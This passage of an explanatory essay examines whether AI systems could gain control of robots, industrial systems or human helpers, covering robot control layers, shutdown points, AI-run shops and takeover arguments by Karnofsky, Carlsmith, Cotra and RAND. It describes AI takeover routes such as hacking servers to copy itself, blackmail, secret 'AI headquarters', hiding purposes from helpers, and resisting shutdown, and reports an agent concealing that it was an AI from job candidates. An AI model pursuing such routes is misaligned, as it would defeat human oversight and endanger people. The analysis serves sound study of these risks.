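# Whether AI systems would gain control of robots and machinery, and what that means for oversight

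## How an AI system comes to control a machine

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot arm, car, drone or humanoid. These machines all have actuators, the parts (motors, valves, grippers) that turn a control signal into motion or force. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place the field where two older ones overlap: classical robots, which have bodies but little capacity to reason, and software agents, which reason and carry out tasks but have no body. They also concede that the term is partly a marketing device.

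Today's most capable AI systems run in data centres and affect the world mostly through software, by writing text and code, calling other programs and dealing with people. People disagree about whether these systems would come to control machines as well, and whether humans could still oversee and stop them if they did. Much of the disagreement depends on fairly ordinary engineering.

### From an instruction to a motor

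*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a July 2026 Google DeepMind demonstration in which a humanoid robot, Apptronik's Apollo 2, was instructed to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf. The robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put it in place. Typically, three layers of software running at very different speeds translate an instruction like this into commands for the motors.

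The top layer is a vision-language model, closely related to the models behind chatbots. It takes in the instruction and the camera images and works out the steps: go to the table, grasp the cup, carry it over, let go. It also supplies general knowledge, such as what a cup is and which way up it should stand. This layer is slow for machinery. In GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots from the chip maker NVIDIA, it runs 10 times a second (10 hertz), according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026). The humanoid maker Figure publishes no rate for its current planner, but Curiosity's catalogue entry *Figure Helix (Figure 02)* lists the 2025 version at about 7 to 9 hertz.

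Next comes the layer that chooses movements. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and puts out robot movements. (Some designs do the planning and the movement in one network, so the name often covers the top two layers together.) Kadam and Parsa write the job of such a model as

π(A_t | o_t), with A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+H−1}].

Here o_t is the model's input at time t, which consists of the images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. The output A_t is a "chunk" of the next H actions, and π gives the probability of each possible chunk given that input. Predicting a chunk instead of a single action lets a slow network control a robot that needs frequent commands, because the robot can carry out one chunk while the network computes the next. GR00T N1 takes about 64 milliseconds to produce 16 actions. If the robot carries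 them out at the model's stated 120 hertz, they last about 133 milliseconds, so the next chunk is ready before they run out. If the network starts computing only after the robot finishes a chunk, the robot pauses between chunks.

The bottom layer drives the motors. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* gives the clearest account of it. In Figure's system, the middle layer sets target positions for every joint 200 times a second, and a small network called System 0 turns those targets into actuator commands 1,000 times a second while keeping the robot balanced. System 0 has 10 million parameters, which is tiny for a modern network, and Figure trained it in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of human movement. It receives joint states and the motion of the robot's base, but no images or text, so it has no representation of objects such as cups or shelves. Its task is still not trivial, because a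 body never follows a planned path exactly. *HWAM* (2026), a paper on humanoid control, describes the same arrangement and treats the gap between planned and actual movement as a separate problem.

Figure's *Helix*, the announcement of the company's earlier model, gives the reason for not using one large network for everything: vision-language models are more general than the older networks that move robots, but slower. The rates vary considerably between designs. *NebulaVLA* (2026) pairs a planner at about 10 hertz with a controller at only about 20, and RT-2, the 2023 model for which researchers coined the term "vision-language-action", ran at 1 to 3 hertz in its largest version. Figure's numbers come from the company itself, and The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the company's demonstration film came without error rates or a count of attempts.

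Oversight depends partly on what passes between the layers. In GR00T N1 and Helix, the planner passes down a list of numbers that no supervisor can read. In other designs, which Kadam and Parsa call hierarchical, it passes down something legible, such as a short written subtask or a path drawn on the image. A person or a second program could inspect this before the robot moves.

The planner can also come from a different maker than the rest of the system. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, present a planning model that hands movement over to whatever action model a developer supplies. Google also tested it with a human operator handling the movement. A language model can therefore direct a machine without being able to control its motors, as long as an action model or a person can. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "embodiment gain"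 for the shift from informational to physical capabilities that occurs when a model is connected to sensors and actuators, with no advance in the underlying model. Familiar faults then have physical effects, so the kind of error that makes a chatbot misdescribe what is on a table can make a robot grasp incorrectly.

### The machines, and how closely people steer them

The simplest robots discussed here are fixed arms, which stand in one place and weld, sort or pack. Wheeled robots carry goods across warehouse floors. Quadrupeds, four-legged machines such as Boston Dynamics' Spot, can handle stairs and rough ground, while humanoids are meant for spaces laid out for human bodies. The other usual types are drones and road vehicles. Increasingly, the same software works across these types. NavFoM, a navigation model in Kadam and Parsa's survey, covers quadrupeds, drones, wheeled robots and cars.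 Cars also have much the same layers as robots. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts steering, braking and propulsion at the bottom, route and motion planning higher up, and remote maps, fleet data and software updates at the top.

Industrial control systems are the computers that run physical processes in factories, power plants and water works. Security specialists also use the broader term "operational technology", which Smart Water Magazine defines as the systems that monitor and control physical industrial processes. Unlike walking or wheeled robots, industrial control systems stay in place, and they need not contain any AI. But their actuators are pumps, valves and switches that whole cities may depend on, and some connect to office networks.

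Feng and colleagues use "embodied AI" only for systems that learn and that act on feedback from their surroundings. This excludes an arm that repeats a programmed path and a machine under teleoperation, where a person at a distance controls the movements directly, by joystick or by wearing a motion-tracking rig. With remote assistance, the machine controls its own movements and a distant person gives advice or approval. A self-driving car might stop at a blocked lane and wait for someone in an office to confirm that it may go round. A fully autonomous machine completes its task with no person involved. Films of robots rarely show which kind of control is in use, so Figure states that nobody teleoperated the robots in its films.

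Teleoperation requires roughly one person per machine, and that person sees everything the machine does. Remote assistance lets a few people cover many machines, but they mostly see the situations the machines refer to them, so oversight then depends on the machines requesting help at the right moment. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests, among other things, whether a planning model requests human help when it is uncertain.

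### Four routes to moving things

The simplest way is for a manufacturer to build the AI into the machine. Parada describes Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, an action model that Google DeepMind designed to run on the robot itself. Developers can adapt it to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, according to Parada. The model is made to control the robot's body, so it does not need to seize control.

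Owners can also grant access through software. To connect Gemini Robotics ER 2 to a robot, a developer declares the robot's functions as "tools", the same mechanism that lets a chatbot call a search engine. In Hansen and Xu's demonstration, the tools are Spot's navigation and arm commands, and the robot fetches a packet of popcorn on request. Google has opened the planning model to developers generally and published the demonstration code. Whoever grants this kind of access can revoke it if they notice a reason to.

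An AI system can also break in, or help someone else do so. In January 2026, unknown attackers got into the office network of the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, using Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, an industrial security company that examined the evidence, reports that Claude identified a server linked to the utility's control systems, although the attackers had shown no prior interest in such systems. Claude then ran an automated password attack against the server. The attack failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruders reached the control systems. People started the break-in, so it is evidence of what AI can contribute to an intrusion, but little evidence of what an AI system would do unprompted. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, got further in a simulation, completing a seven-step attack on an industrial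 control system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

The remaining route is for an AI system to get people to act for it, by paying, persuading or managing them, which requires no machine. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Andon Market, a shop where an AI agent named Luna handles hiring, stock and prices, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. Their legal employer is Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment, which guarantees their pay and legal protections. Andon Labs could overrule Luna or close the shop, but people still put goods on the shelves on Luna's instructions.

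### Where the model runs

Switching off an AI-controlled machine means different things depending on where the software runs. A model can run on a computer inside the machine, or remotely, in a data centre or on a workstation that the machine reaches through a network. Many systems split the work. The first Gemini Robotics model kept its large network in the cloud and a smaller one on the robot, and took about a quarter of a second to get from camera input to movement. Running a model remotely can add little delay. For π0, an action model from 2024, Kadam and Parsa list 73 milliseconds per chunk of actions on board and 86 over Wi-Fi.

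Large models tend to run on computers outside the robot. Among the main models in the survey, every one whose developers name their hardware runs on a desktop or data-centre graphics processor or on cloud chips. Processors small enough to fit inside a robot appear only for the smaller half of a system split in two. This is changing for smaller models. Those with under a billion parameters can run on consumer hardware, and Google's on-device model needs no network connection.

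If the planner runs remotely, its operator can cut off every robot it directs by closing an account or a connection. What the robots do next depends on how their makers designed them to respond to a lost signal. One navigation system in the survey tolerates delays of up to six seconds because a small network on the robot keeps adjusting the last guidance it received, so cutting the link might not stop the robot at once. A humanoid also can't simply shut down in mid-stride, because it falls over without its balance controller. Emergency stops and safety controllers exist to stop the robot's body, which is a separate task from stopping the planner.

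When the model runs on the machine itself, there may be no central switch to turn off all the machines. Someone has to go to each one or send an over-the-air update, which delivers new software to many machines at once through a network. Anyone else who gained control of the update channel could also send software to the machines.

The converse case, in which someone switches off a robot but the model directing it keeps running in a data centre, gets less attention. The model can go on directing other robots, or the people working in a shop.

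### Three questions and five views

Arguments about AI and machines often conflate three questions. The first is whether an AI system would try to obtain machines. The worry concerns misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Such a system might seek control of machines as an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps with many other goals. The second question is whether the system could get machines by hacking, purchase or persuasion, and whether those machines would be good enough to matter. The third is whether people would give it machines anyway, because the work gets cheaper or a competitor has already done so.

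These questions can have different answers. An AI system with no interest in machines could end up running a great many of them because companies found that convenient. A system that tried to acquire them might find that the available robots break down or need a technician every few days. Evidence on one question is also weak evidence on the others. Spot's errand for popcorn shows that people will connect a language model to a robot, but not whether any model would seek such a connection. The Monterrey case doesn't show that either, because the intent there was human.

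There are five views on these questions. Some people think an AI can gain power without a body, because software, money and people who follow instructions are already enough to influence most of what matters. Others agree that this may be enough to gain power, but think an AI would need machines before it could do without people, since someone or something has to keep the power stations and chip factories running. A third group expects people to hand over control of machines willingly, one useful deployment at a time, without any seizure by AI. Sceptics reply that the physical world will hold AI back, because robots are hard to build, slow to multiply and clumsy outside the laboratory. A fifth group thinks the nearer danger is that human attackers or AI systems will hijack robots, vehicles and control systems already in service and use them against the people around them.

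## The view that an AI can gain power without a body

People who hold this view reason from how humans get power. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that history's most powerful rulers rose through words rather than physical strength. They got other people to fight and work for them, and an AI system can produce words too. *Memetic Judo #2*, an online essay for readers who think software is harmless until someone puts it into a robot, makes the same comparison by pointing out that a dictator couldn't invade another country on his own either.

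Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives a version that doesn't require AI to be cleverer than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes that a developer trains a system able to do whatever a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. In his simplified example, training takes 10³⁰ operations, while one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation that went into training would therefore pay for

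10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time,

which is roughly 300 million copies working for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. Karnofsky then asks readers to picture a comparably huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks anyone who would worry about them should worry about the AIs.

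Karnofsky deliberately assumes that the AIs coordinate against humanity and asks only whether they could win, so his argument has no bearing on whether any AI would try.

### What takes the place of a robot

In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI isn't confined to its owner's servers as long as it can reach users or the wider internet. Each channel that they and Karnofsky describe lets an AI do a job that would otherwise need a machine.

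An AI with money could buy what it would otherwise need robots to build, fetch or seize. Karnofsky expects AIs to earn money from research and from trading on financial markets. Customers can already rent server time remotely, and an AI could sign a contract digitally and pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency. The seller's employees would install and maintain the servers.

An AI that people wanted to switch off might need machines to defend its data centre, or it might persuade enough people to support it that it wouldn't need the machines. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a chatbot model known for flattering its users, a great many of them demanded it back. The model hadn't been trying to recruit anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares cite this case and ask what a capable AI could achieve if it did try. The episode shows that people will lobby for a model they like, but complaining takes a user almost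 no effort, and breaking the law on a model's behalf would be a much bigger step.

Hiring people is the most direct substitute for having a body, because workers can see, move around, handle objects and usually deal with obstacles such as locked doors. An AI can sometimes get people to act without paying them. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a language model that inadvertently caused hundreds of people to turn up for a nonexistent Halloween parade.

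An AI without a body could use blackmail instead of physical force, since a threat to reveal a secret can make people do things they would refuse to do for pay. Karnofsky suggests that threats might work on political leaders or on the heads of companies that run many AIs, whose cooperation would be more useful than that of any number of couriers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The comparison is limited because such bosses have usually built their organisations while free, and people outside make their threats credible.

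Many pumps and switches already have actuators and a network connection, so an AI could operate them by breaking into computers instead of using a robot to work the controls. Intrusion can also provide computing power. Karnofsky describes AIs that exploit security holes in their own company's servers to use the hardware for their own purposes while appearing to do the company's work. A later section covers how far AI agents got with real intrusions in 2026.

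The last channel is human help in a biology lab. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, could plausibly do without robots if it had a couple of assistants there. The assistants would do the physical work that automated equipment might otherwise do, and whatever they made would take the place of an army. This channel has the least evidence behind it. It requires an AI well beyond current systems, and it assumes that a couple of people could make the AI's designs work without the many failed experiments that laboratory work normally involves.

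Humans could try to stop the AIs by unplugging their servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, since most of the hardware may sit in a few places that people could shut down or attack. He suggests that the AIs could respond by setting up an "AI headquarters", a property where they can run servers safely. Human allies would buy or rent it, so on paper it would belong to people and the authorities would have trouble recognising it. The headquarters would earn money and expand until it was dangerous enough that governments hesitated to attack it, as they do with many small countries. Karnofsky thinks that even a single AI could start this process by hacking into enough servers to copy itself and recruiting a few people to rent more. From outside, the operation might look like a group of humans running a trading business.

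These writers see a use for robots, but they argue that an AI could gain power through people and software first and get machines later. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a sufficiently capable AI could take over robots if it needed them. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI headquarters eventually builds factories and military equipment.

### AI agents that already direct people

Andon Market, the San Francisco shop run by the AI agent Luna, is one of the best-documented cases. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a payment card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, citing NBC News, Luna found its two workers by advertising on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist and interviewing candidates by video call with its camera off. Luna also commissioned a muralist. A language model with a payment card can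 therefore get a shop fitted out and staffed, at least when a company has signed the lease and guarantees the wages.

Managing the staff went less well. After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on a New York Times report. Luna had approved every request for time off, some at such short notice that the shop had no staff and had to close. It responded to 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, told the Times that she has to "boss the boss" more than in a normal job because Luna forgets things.

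In August 2026 the shop dismissed a worker for the first time. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but failed to apply it. People at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and the lab's staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, claims that Luna could "technically" fire employees. But people prompted this decision and could have refused to act on it, and the workers could have quit at any point.

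Andon Labs runs a similar experiment at a café in Stockholm, with an agent called Mona. Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. Mona was worse at purchasing. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame". *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the café was making fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that the cost of running Mona often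 matched or exceeded the day's revenue.

Other agents hire strangers for single tasks. RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026, lets an AI agent search for people by skill, location and price, post a task, and pay once someone has done it. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives the platform's own count of more than 776,000 sign-ups and describes tasks such as checking that a shop address exists. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that one agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

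Sign-ups are a poor measure of work done, though. Landes reported in *Rent-a-Human* that the site, in its early days, claimed more than 70,000 workers when researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. A $40 job collecting a parcel drew 30 applicants but remained undone. The reporter who wrote Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. The company has since reported larger projects, including an AI-managed laundromat, in its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator. Workers can ignore any advertisement they dislike. A human is usually involved on the hiring side too because, as JURIST notes, most of the agents work for a company or developer who connected them to the site. So far, these are mostly cases of people using AI to hire other people.

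### Helpers who refuse, talk or get arrested

All of these tasks were legal, and most were trivial. To take power from people who object, an AI would need helpers for much riskier work. A human helper can refuse, tell a friend, go to a newspaper, or take the money and do nothing. Police can arrest one helper and question them about the others. A helper who is being blackmailed has a particular reason to go to the police.

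These risks increase as a scheme involves more people. Suppose, for illustration, that each helper has a 1% chance of reporting the scheme, independently of the others. With n helpers, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.99ⁿ, or about 37% for 100 helpers and less than 1% for 500. Real helpers wouldn't act independently, and one report might not stop the scheme, since the authorities would have to believe it. Still, a headquarters with its own servers, factories and weapons would need many builders, technicians, suppliers and guards, any of whom might report the scheme.

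Helpers can also use persuasion on the AI. Before the shop, Andon Labs had worked on a vending machine run by an AI agent. Wall Street Journal reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A more capable system would presumably be harder to fool, but some of the people an AI works through will still try.

Holders of the view reply that helpers need not know whom they serve. *Memetic Judo #2* begins its list of possible helpers with people who don't know that they work for an AI, such as remote workers, outsourcing firms and the employees of companies it secretly controls. Karnofsky's imagined trading business works in the same way. There is a small piece of real evidence here too. Luna did not tell job candidates that it was an AI when it judged that this would hurt its chances of hiring them, according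 to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own account. (When one applicant asked why the camera was off, Luna did answer that it was an AI.)

This reply works well for secrecy. Someone who only delivers a parcel has nothing to report, and if the chance of a report falls from 1% to 0.01% per helper, a scheme with 500 helpers stays secret about 95% of the time. But unwitting helpers can only do tasks that look ordinary to them. Renting an office looks ordinary, but defending it against the police does not. Many helpers may also stop at once when the truth comes out, because they are loyal only to what they think they are doing.

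Secrecy would also make it harder for workers to correct today's agents. Mona's baristas could catch the mistake about the eggs because they knew what the café was for, and workers who don't know a project's purpose can't correct its manager in that way. Yudkowsky and Soares have far more capable systems in mind, which would need less correcting, so the losses at the shop and the café are weak evidence against their view. The experiments are equally weak evidence that an AI could hold together a large organisation whose members had been misled about its purpose.

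### Who keeps the servers running

The comparison with rulers also points to a problem for the view. A ruler who commands by words has power only while people obey, and many have fallen when their soldiers stopped. An AI depends even more on cooperation. A deposed ruler can survive in exile, but an AI can't survive without working hardware, which needs electricity, cooling and spare parts. Even if the AI's allies own its headquarters, other people generate the electricity and make the parts.

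An AI can't get around this with money if nobody will sell what it needs, or with threats if the people who run the power stations are dead or have walked out. Hacking could let it operate a motorized switch, but not replace a burnt-out transformer. Karnofsky answers that the headquarters would build factories and robots while people were still cooperating. That may be right, but it means the AI needs bodies after all, and before it loses its human helpers. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems and machines that could survive and multiply with all humans gone. An AI might gain influence over people through the channels in this section, but it is unclear how they would make it self-sufficient.

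## The view that an AI needs machines to do without people

An AI that relied on money, persuasion and hacking would still depend on the people who run power stations and chip factories. Those who hold this view think that the dependence gives people a hold over any AI, and that a capable system with goals of its own would therefore have a reason to acquire machines. The argument has five steps:

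1. Some AI systems will have goals that take a long time to achieve.
2. Such a system will usually do better at its goal if it stays in operation.
3. Staying in operation takes electricity, working chips and repairs.
4. People provide all of these and could stop.
5. So the system has a reason to seek control of machines that could provide them instead.

In this argument, machinery is an instrumental goal, useful to the AI for achieving its other goals even if it has no special interest in robots. Hospitals similarly install backup generators because they need electricity to treat patients and the public supply might fail.

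### Goals that outlast a task

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the general version of this argument. He limits it to AI systems that make plans and understand the world well enough to see what power would let them do. Running machinery isn't in itself seeking power. In one of his examples, an AI manages an electricity grid that should serve two towns, but a fault in its objectives makes it supply only one during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm, but the AI isn't trying to gain power. It would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted attempts to take the grid away from it.

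It is unclear whether AI systems will have goals that last long enough to make gaining extra resources worthwhile. In a later essay, from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith imagines a system with ten minutes to finish a piece of code. Extra computing power might help, but the system may not have time to get it by hacking. He thinks that many of the tasks people want from AI are fairly short, and he sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that plan over unlimited periods. But some customers will want longer plans, such as growing a company over five years or managing retirement savings. Training could also produce a long-term goal by accident. For example, developers who want a harmless system might get one that also tries to minimise harm in the distant future.

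Doubt about whether AI systems will have long-term goals matters more for machinery than for other kinds of power, because a chip factory takes years to build, whereas an AI can use a hacked computer at once. The graphics processors that AI models run on last about five to seven years, according to the research group AI Impacts. A system with a one-year goal would therefore have little use for a chip factory, although it would need electricity the whole time. The argument is strongest for goals that extend over decades, but these are also the goals that companies have the least commercial reason to give an AI.

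### Why stay in operation

According to Carlsmith's report, staying in operation would help an AI because an agent with more options is more likely to have a good one, and an agent that someone has switched off has none. His list of widely useful goals, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, includes self-preservation and acquiring resources. Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized a similar argument in 2019, though Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, disputes how much such theorems establish.

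Carlsmith also cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team got a direct reward for touching the blocks and ramps, but both learned to take control of them. The hiders barricaded themselves in with blocks. When the seekers began using a ramp to get over the barricade, the hiders learned to lock the ramp away first. The experiment shows how an interest in objects can arise from an unrelated goal. However, it shows this only in a very simple world, which OpenAI seems to have designed to see whether agents would learn to use tools.

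Most people plan ahead without seeking much power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how hard the power is to get. Few people try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The reply is fair, but it also limits the argument about machines, because taking charge of power stations and chip factories is much more like starting the company.

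Some critics attribute human ambition to evolution, which AI systems haven't gone through. Carlsmith thinks the simple version of this objection misses the point, since power is useful to an agent whatever process produced it. He takes more seriously the possibility that training will teach AI systems not to consider plans for gaining power at all. Such a system would have to understand what power could do for it and still consistently ignore this. He suspects this would be difficult, but says it would be great news for safety if it proved easy.

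Another system can also pursue an AI's goals after that AI is shut down. Yamakawa (2024) points out in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* that AI software is easy to copy and store, almost independently of its hardware. An AI might therefore accept a shutdown if a copy of it, or a successor with the same goals, would run later. But either one would need a working computer and someone to start it, so the AI would still depend on people, even if it no longer depended on one data centre.

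### Power, chips and repair

Yamakawa lists 21 technologies that AI systems would need to maintain themselves. They include self-repair, supplies of spare parts, energy, raw materials, advanced sensors and the ability to make new hardware. He then asked several language models to rate how hard each would be to develop, with different amounts of human help. The ratings suggest that complete independence could take more than a century at current levels of technology. That figure deserves little weight, because the models relied on general knowledge from their training and had no engineering data. The list is more useful, since it shows how much AI systems would need besides robots.

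An AI might get by with much less than today's industry provides. It could run more copies on the same chips by moving to smaller models or more efficient code. Cotra accepts that AI systems might begin this way, but she thinks the software improvements would eventually run out. The chips would also keep wearing out. These efficiency gains, or a large stock of spare processors, could give an AI extra years to find a permanent solution.

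### People who could stop

As long as AI systems can't maintain themselves, people can use their physical abilities to bargain with them. Yamakawa suggests that humanity might delay AI self-sufficiency to keep this advantage, but warns that doing so could entrench conflict with any AI system that is meant to preserve itself.

An AI's dependence on people may be hard to use against it in practice. A power station that supplies a data centre may also supply homes and hospitals, so its operators can't turn it off without cutting their power too. The operators might not know that anything was wrong, or might disagree with the people who wanted the AI shut down. Some would lose their income. But people wouldn't need to withdraw everything at once. AI Impacts notes that only a few companies can do each stage of making advanced chips, so a refusal at one stage would eventually affect every data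 centre that needed replacements.

An AI's dependence on people would matter even if nobody wanted to switch it off, because a war or an epidemic could still interrupt its supplies.

### From useful to worth attempting

Owning a power station would be useful to most people, but hardly anyone tries to seize one. Similarly, machines could be useful to an AI without being worth the risk of trying to take them. Carlsmith concedes in his later essay that some of his earlier work had been too vague about this. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he identifies five factors in an AI's decision about whether to attempt a takeover, and says that the same factors apply to smaller bids for power:

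- how much it values what it would have after succeeding, which he calls ambition;
- how likely it thinks success is;
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing, which he calls inhibition;
- how much it dislikes the outcomes in which it tries and fails;
- how satisfied it would be with its best alternative.

He treats the choice as roughly a calculation of expected value. In symbols, the AI would go ahead if

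p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S,

where p is the chance of success, A the value of the prize, I the cost of breaking its scruples, F the cost of failure and S the value of the best alternative.

Carlsmith illustrates the factors with an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She puts her chances at 50% and would have to live abroad under a false identity afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she values the money at 10 and her present life at 4. Her dislike of lying and stealing takes 3 off the value of success, and failure is worth −8 overall. The attempt is then worth 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 8 = −0.5, which is less than 4, so she stays in her job. She would go ahead only if her chance of success were above 80%. Better pay, tighter security or an upbringing that made her honest could discourage her, though her employer can't change her upbringing. Carlsmith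 thinks AI developers can likewise work on both a system's motivations and its options.

Carlsmith argues that the traditional case for worrying about AI skips most of these details because it assumes a system that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Such a system wouldn't have to worry about failure, and if it objected to killing, it could probably find a route that didn't count as killing by its own definition. Even a tiny benefit would then be enough reason to take over. Bostrom's example is an AI told to make at least one paperclip, which takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists. A weaker system would have to consider what it could lose, and Matthew Barnett, in a comment on Carlsmith's essay, gives the downsides of violent takeover as a reason to be less worried.

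An AI that needs power and chips can often get them without seizing machines. Its developer already pays for electricity, repairs and new hardware, and has good reason to continue while the system is profitable. Seizing a power station would be conspicuous, and the AI would still need people to run it. Seizure becomes more attractive if the developer plans to shut the system down or retrain it, because relying on the developer is then a much worse option. It also becomes more attractive if robots already run the power station, because it is then more likely to succeed. The argument implies that an AI always has some reason to want machines, but whether it would act on that reason depends on its circumstances.

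### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", a term people use too loosely for it to settle arguments. Self-sufficient AI includes the AI systems and the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them. The systems would have to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely without humans, so repairing existing equipment would not be enough. They would have to mine very pure quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings and power plants for the chips. They would also have to find substitutes for raw materials that ran short, and might have to prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

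An AI could have all the necessary abilities and still not meet this definition. If it knew how to run power plants through robots but people still did the work, and those people suddenly died, it might lose electricity before it could build enough robots. Cotra accepts that the definition depends on what people have actually automated, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate quickly once they can. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI will meet the definition. She thinks it more likely than not within ten years, while his median estimate is 50 years.

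Cotra treats self-sufficiency as a condition for human extinction caused by AI, but not for every loss of control. AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would lose the people who kept them running, but they might rule the world while people still did essential physical work. They could also become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they needed, perhaps in secret. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a grant-maker's research note, cites her for the stronger claim that any durable takeover requires self-sufficiency, but she says it is plausible that AI systems could keep robust control without it. How long they could keep control would depend on whether the people doing the physical work were able to refuse.

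Her condition for extinction assumes that the systems want to survive and judge their position correctly. An AI that did not care about its own future, or overestimated its skills, might kill everyone and then stop working.

### RAND's study of extinction

A 2025 study at RAND, an American research organisation, arrived at a similar condition by a different method. Michael Vermeer, a scientist there, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, disease or climate change, not whether it would try.

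The team doubts that nuclear weapons would be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Disease is a more plausible method. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The climate scenario relies on industrial gases that trap much more heat than the same amount of carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable, but the AI would have to arrange their production without international monitors noticing.

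The team concluded that an AI would need four things, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control over the key physical systems behind the threat, such as missile launch systems or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without humans to support it.

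An AI might get control of the physical systems by hacking or through human helpers, so meeting that condition doesn't necessarily require robots. It would be harder for the AI to keep operating without humans if it had no machines. Vermeer explains that the AI would need to take further action after society had begun to collapse, when the technicians who maintained it might be dead or in hiding. This is a lower standard than Cotra's, because the AI would have to last only until it had killed the remaining survivors, while her definition requires it to keep growing afterwards.

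Critics who specialise in existential risk reply that extinction is the wrong test, because conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of a Dutch population of nine million, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control in a comparable way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any period. The critics also see no reason why a system far more intelligent than the researchers would limit itself to the three methods they examined.

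This is a good objection to taking comfort from the study. According to The Sociable, the study itself acknowledges that an AI with enough access to critical systems could cause considerable devastation. But the Rotterdam example doesn't show that an AI could do without machines. The Dutch surrendered to an army with bombers, and an AI would need similar weapons or people willing to operate them for it. The occupiers also relied on Dutch workers to keep the country running. An AI in their position could wait as long as it liked, but it would have to replace its workers before killing the last of them.

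### If everyone died today

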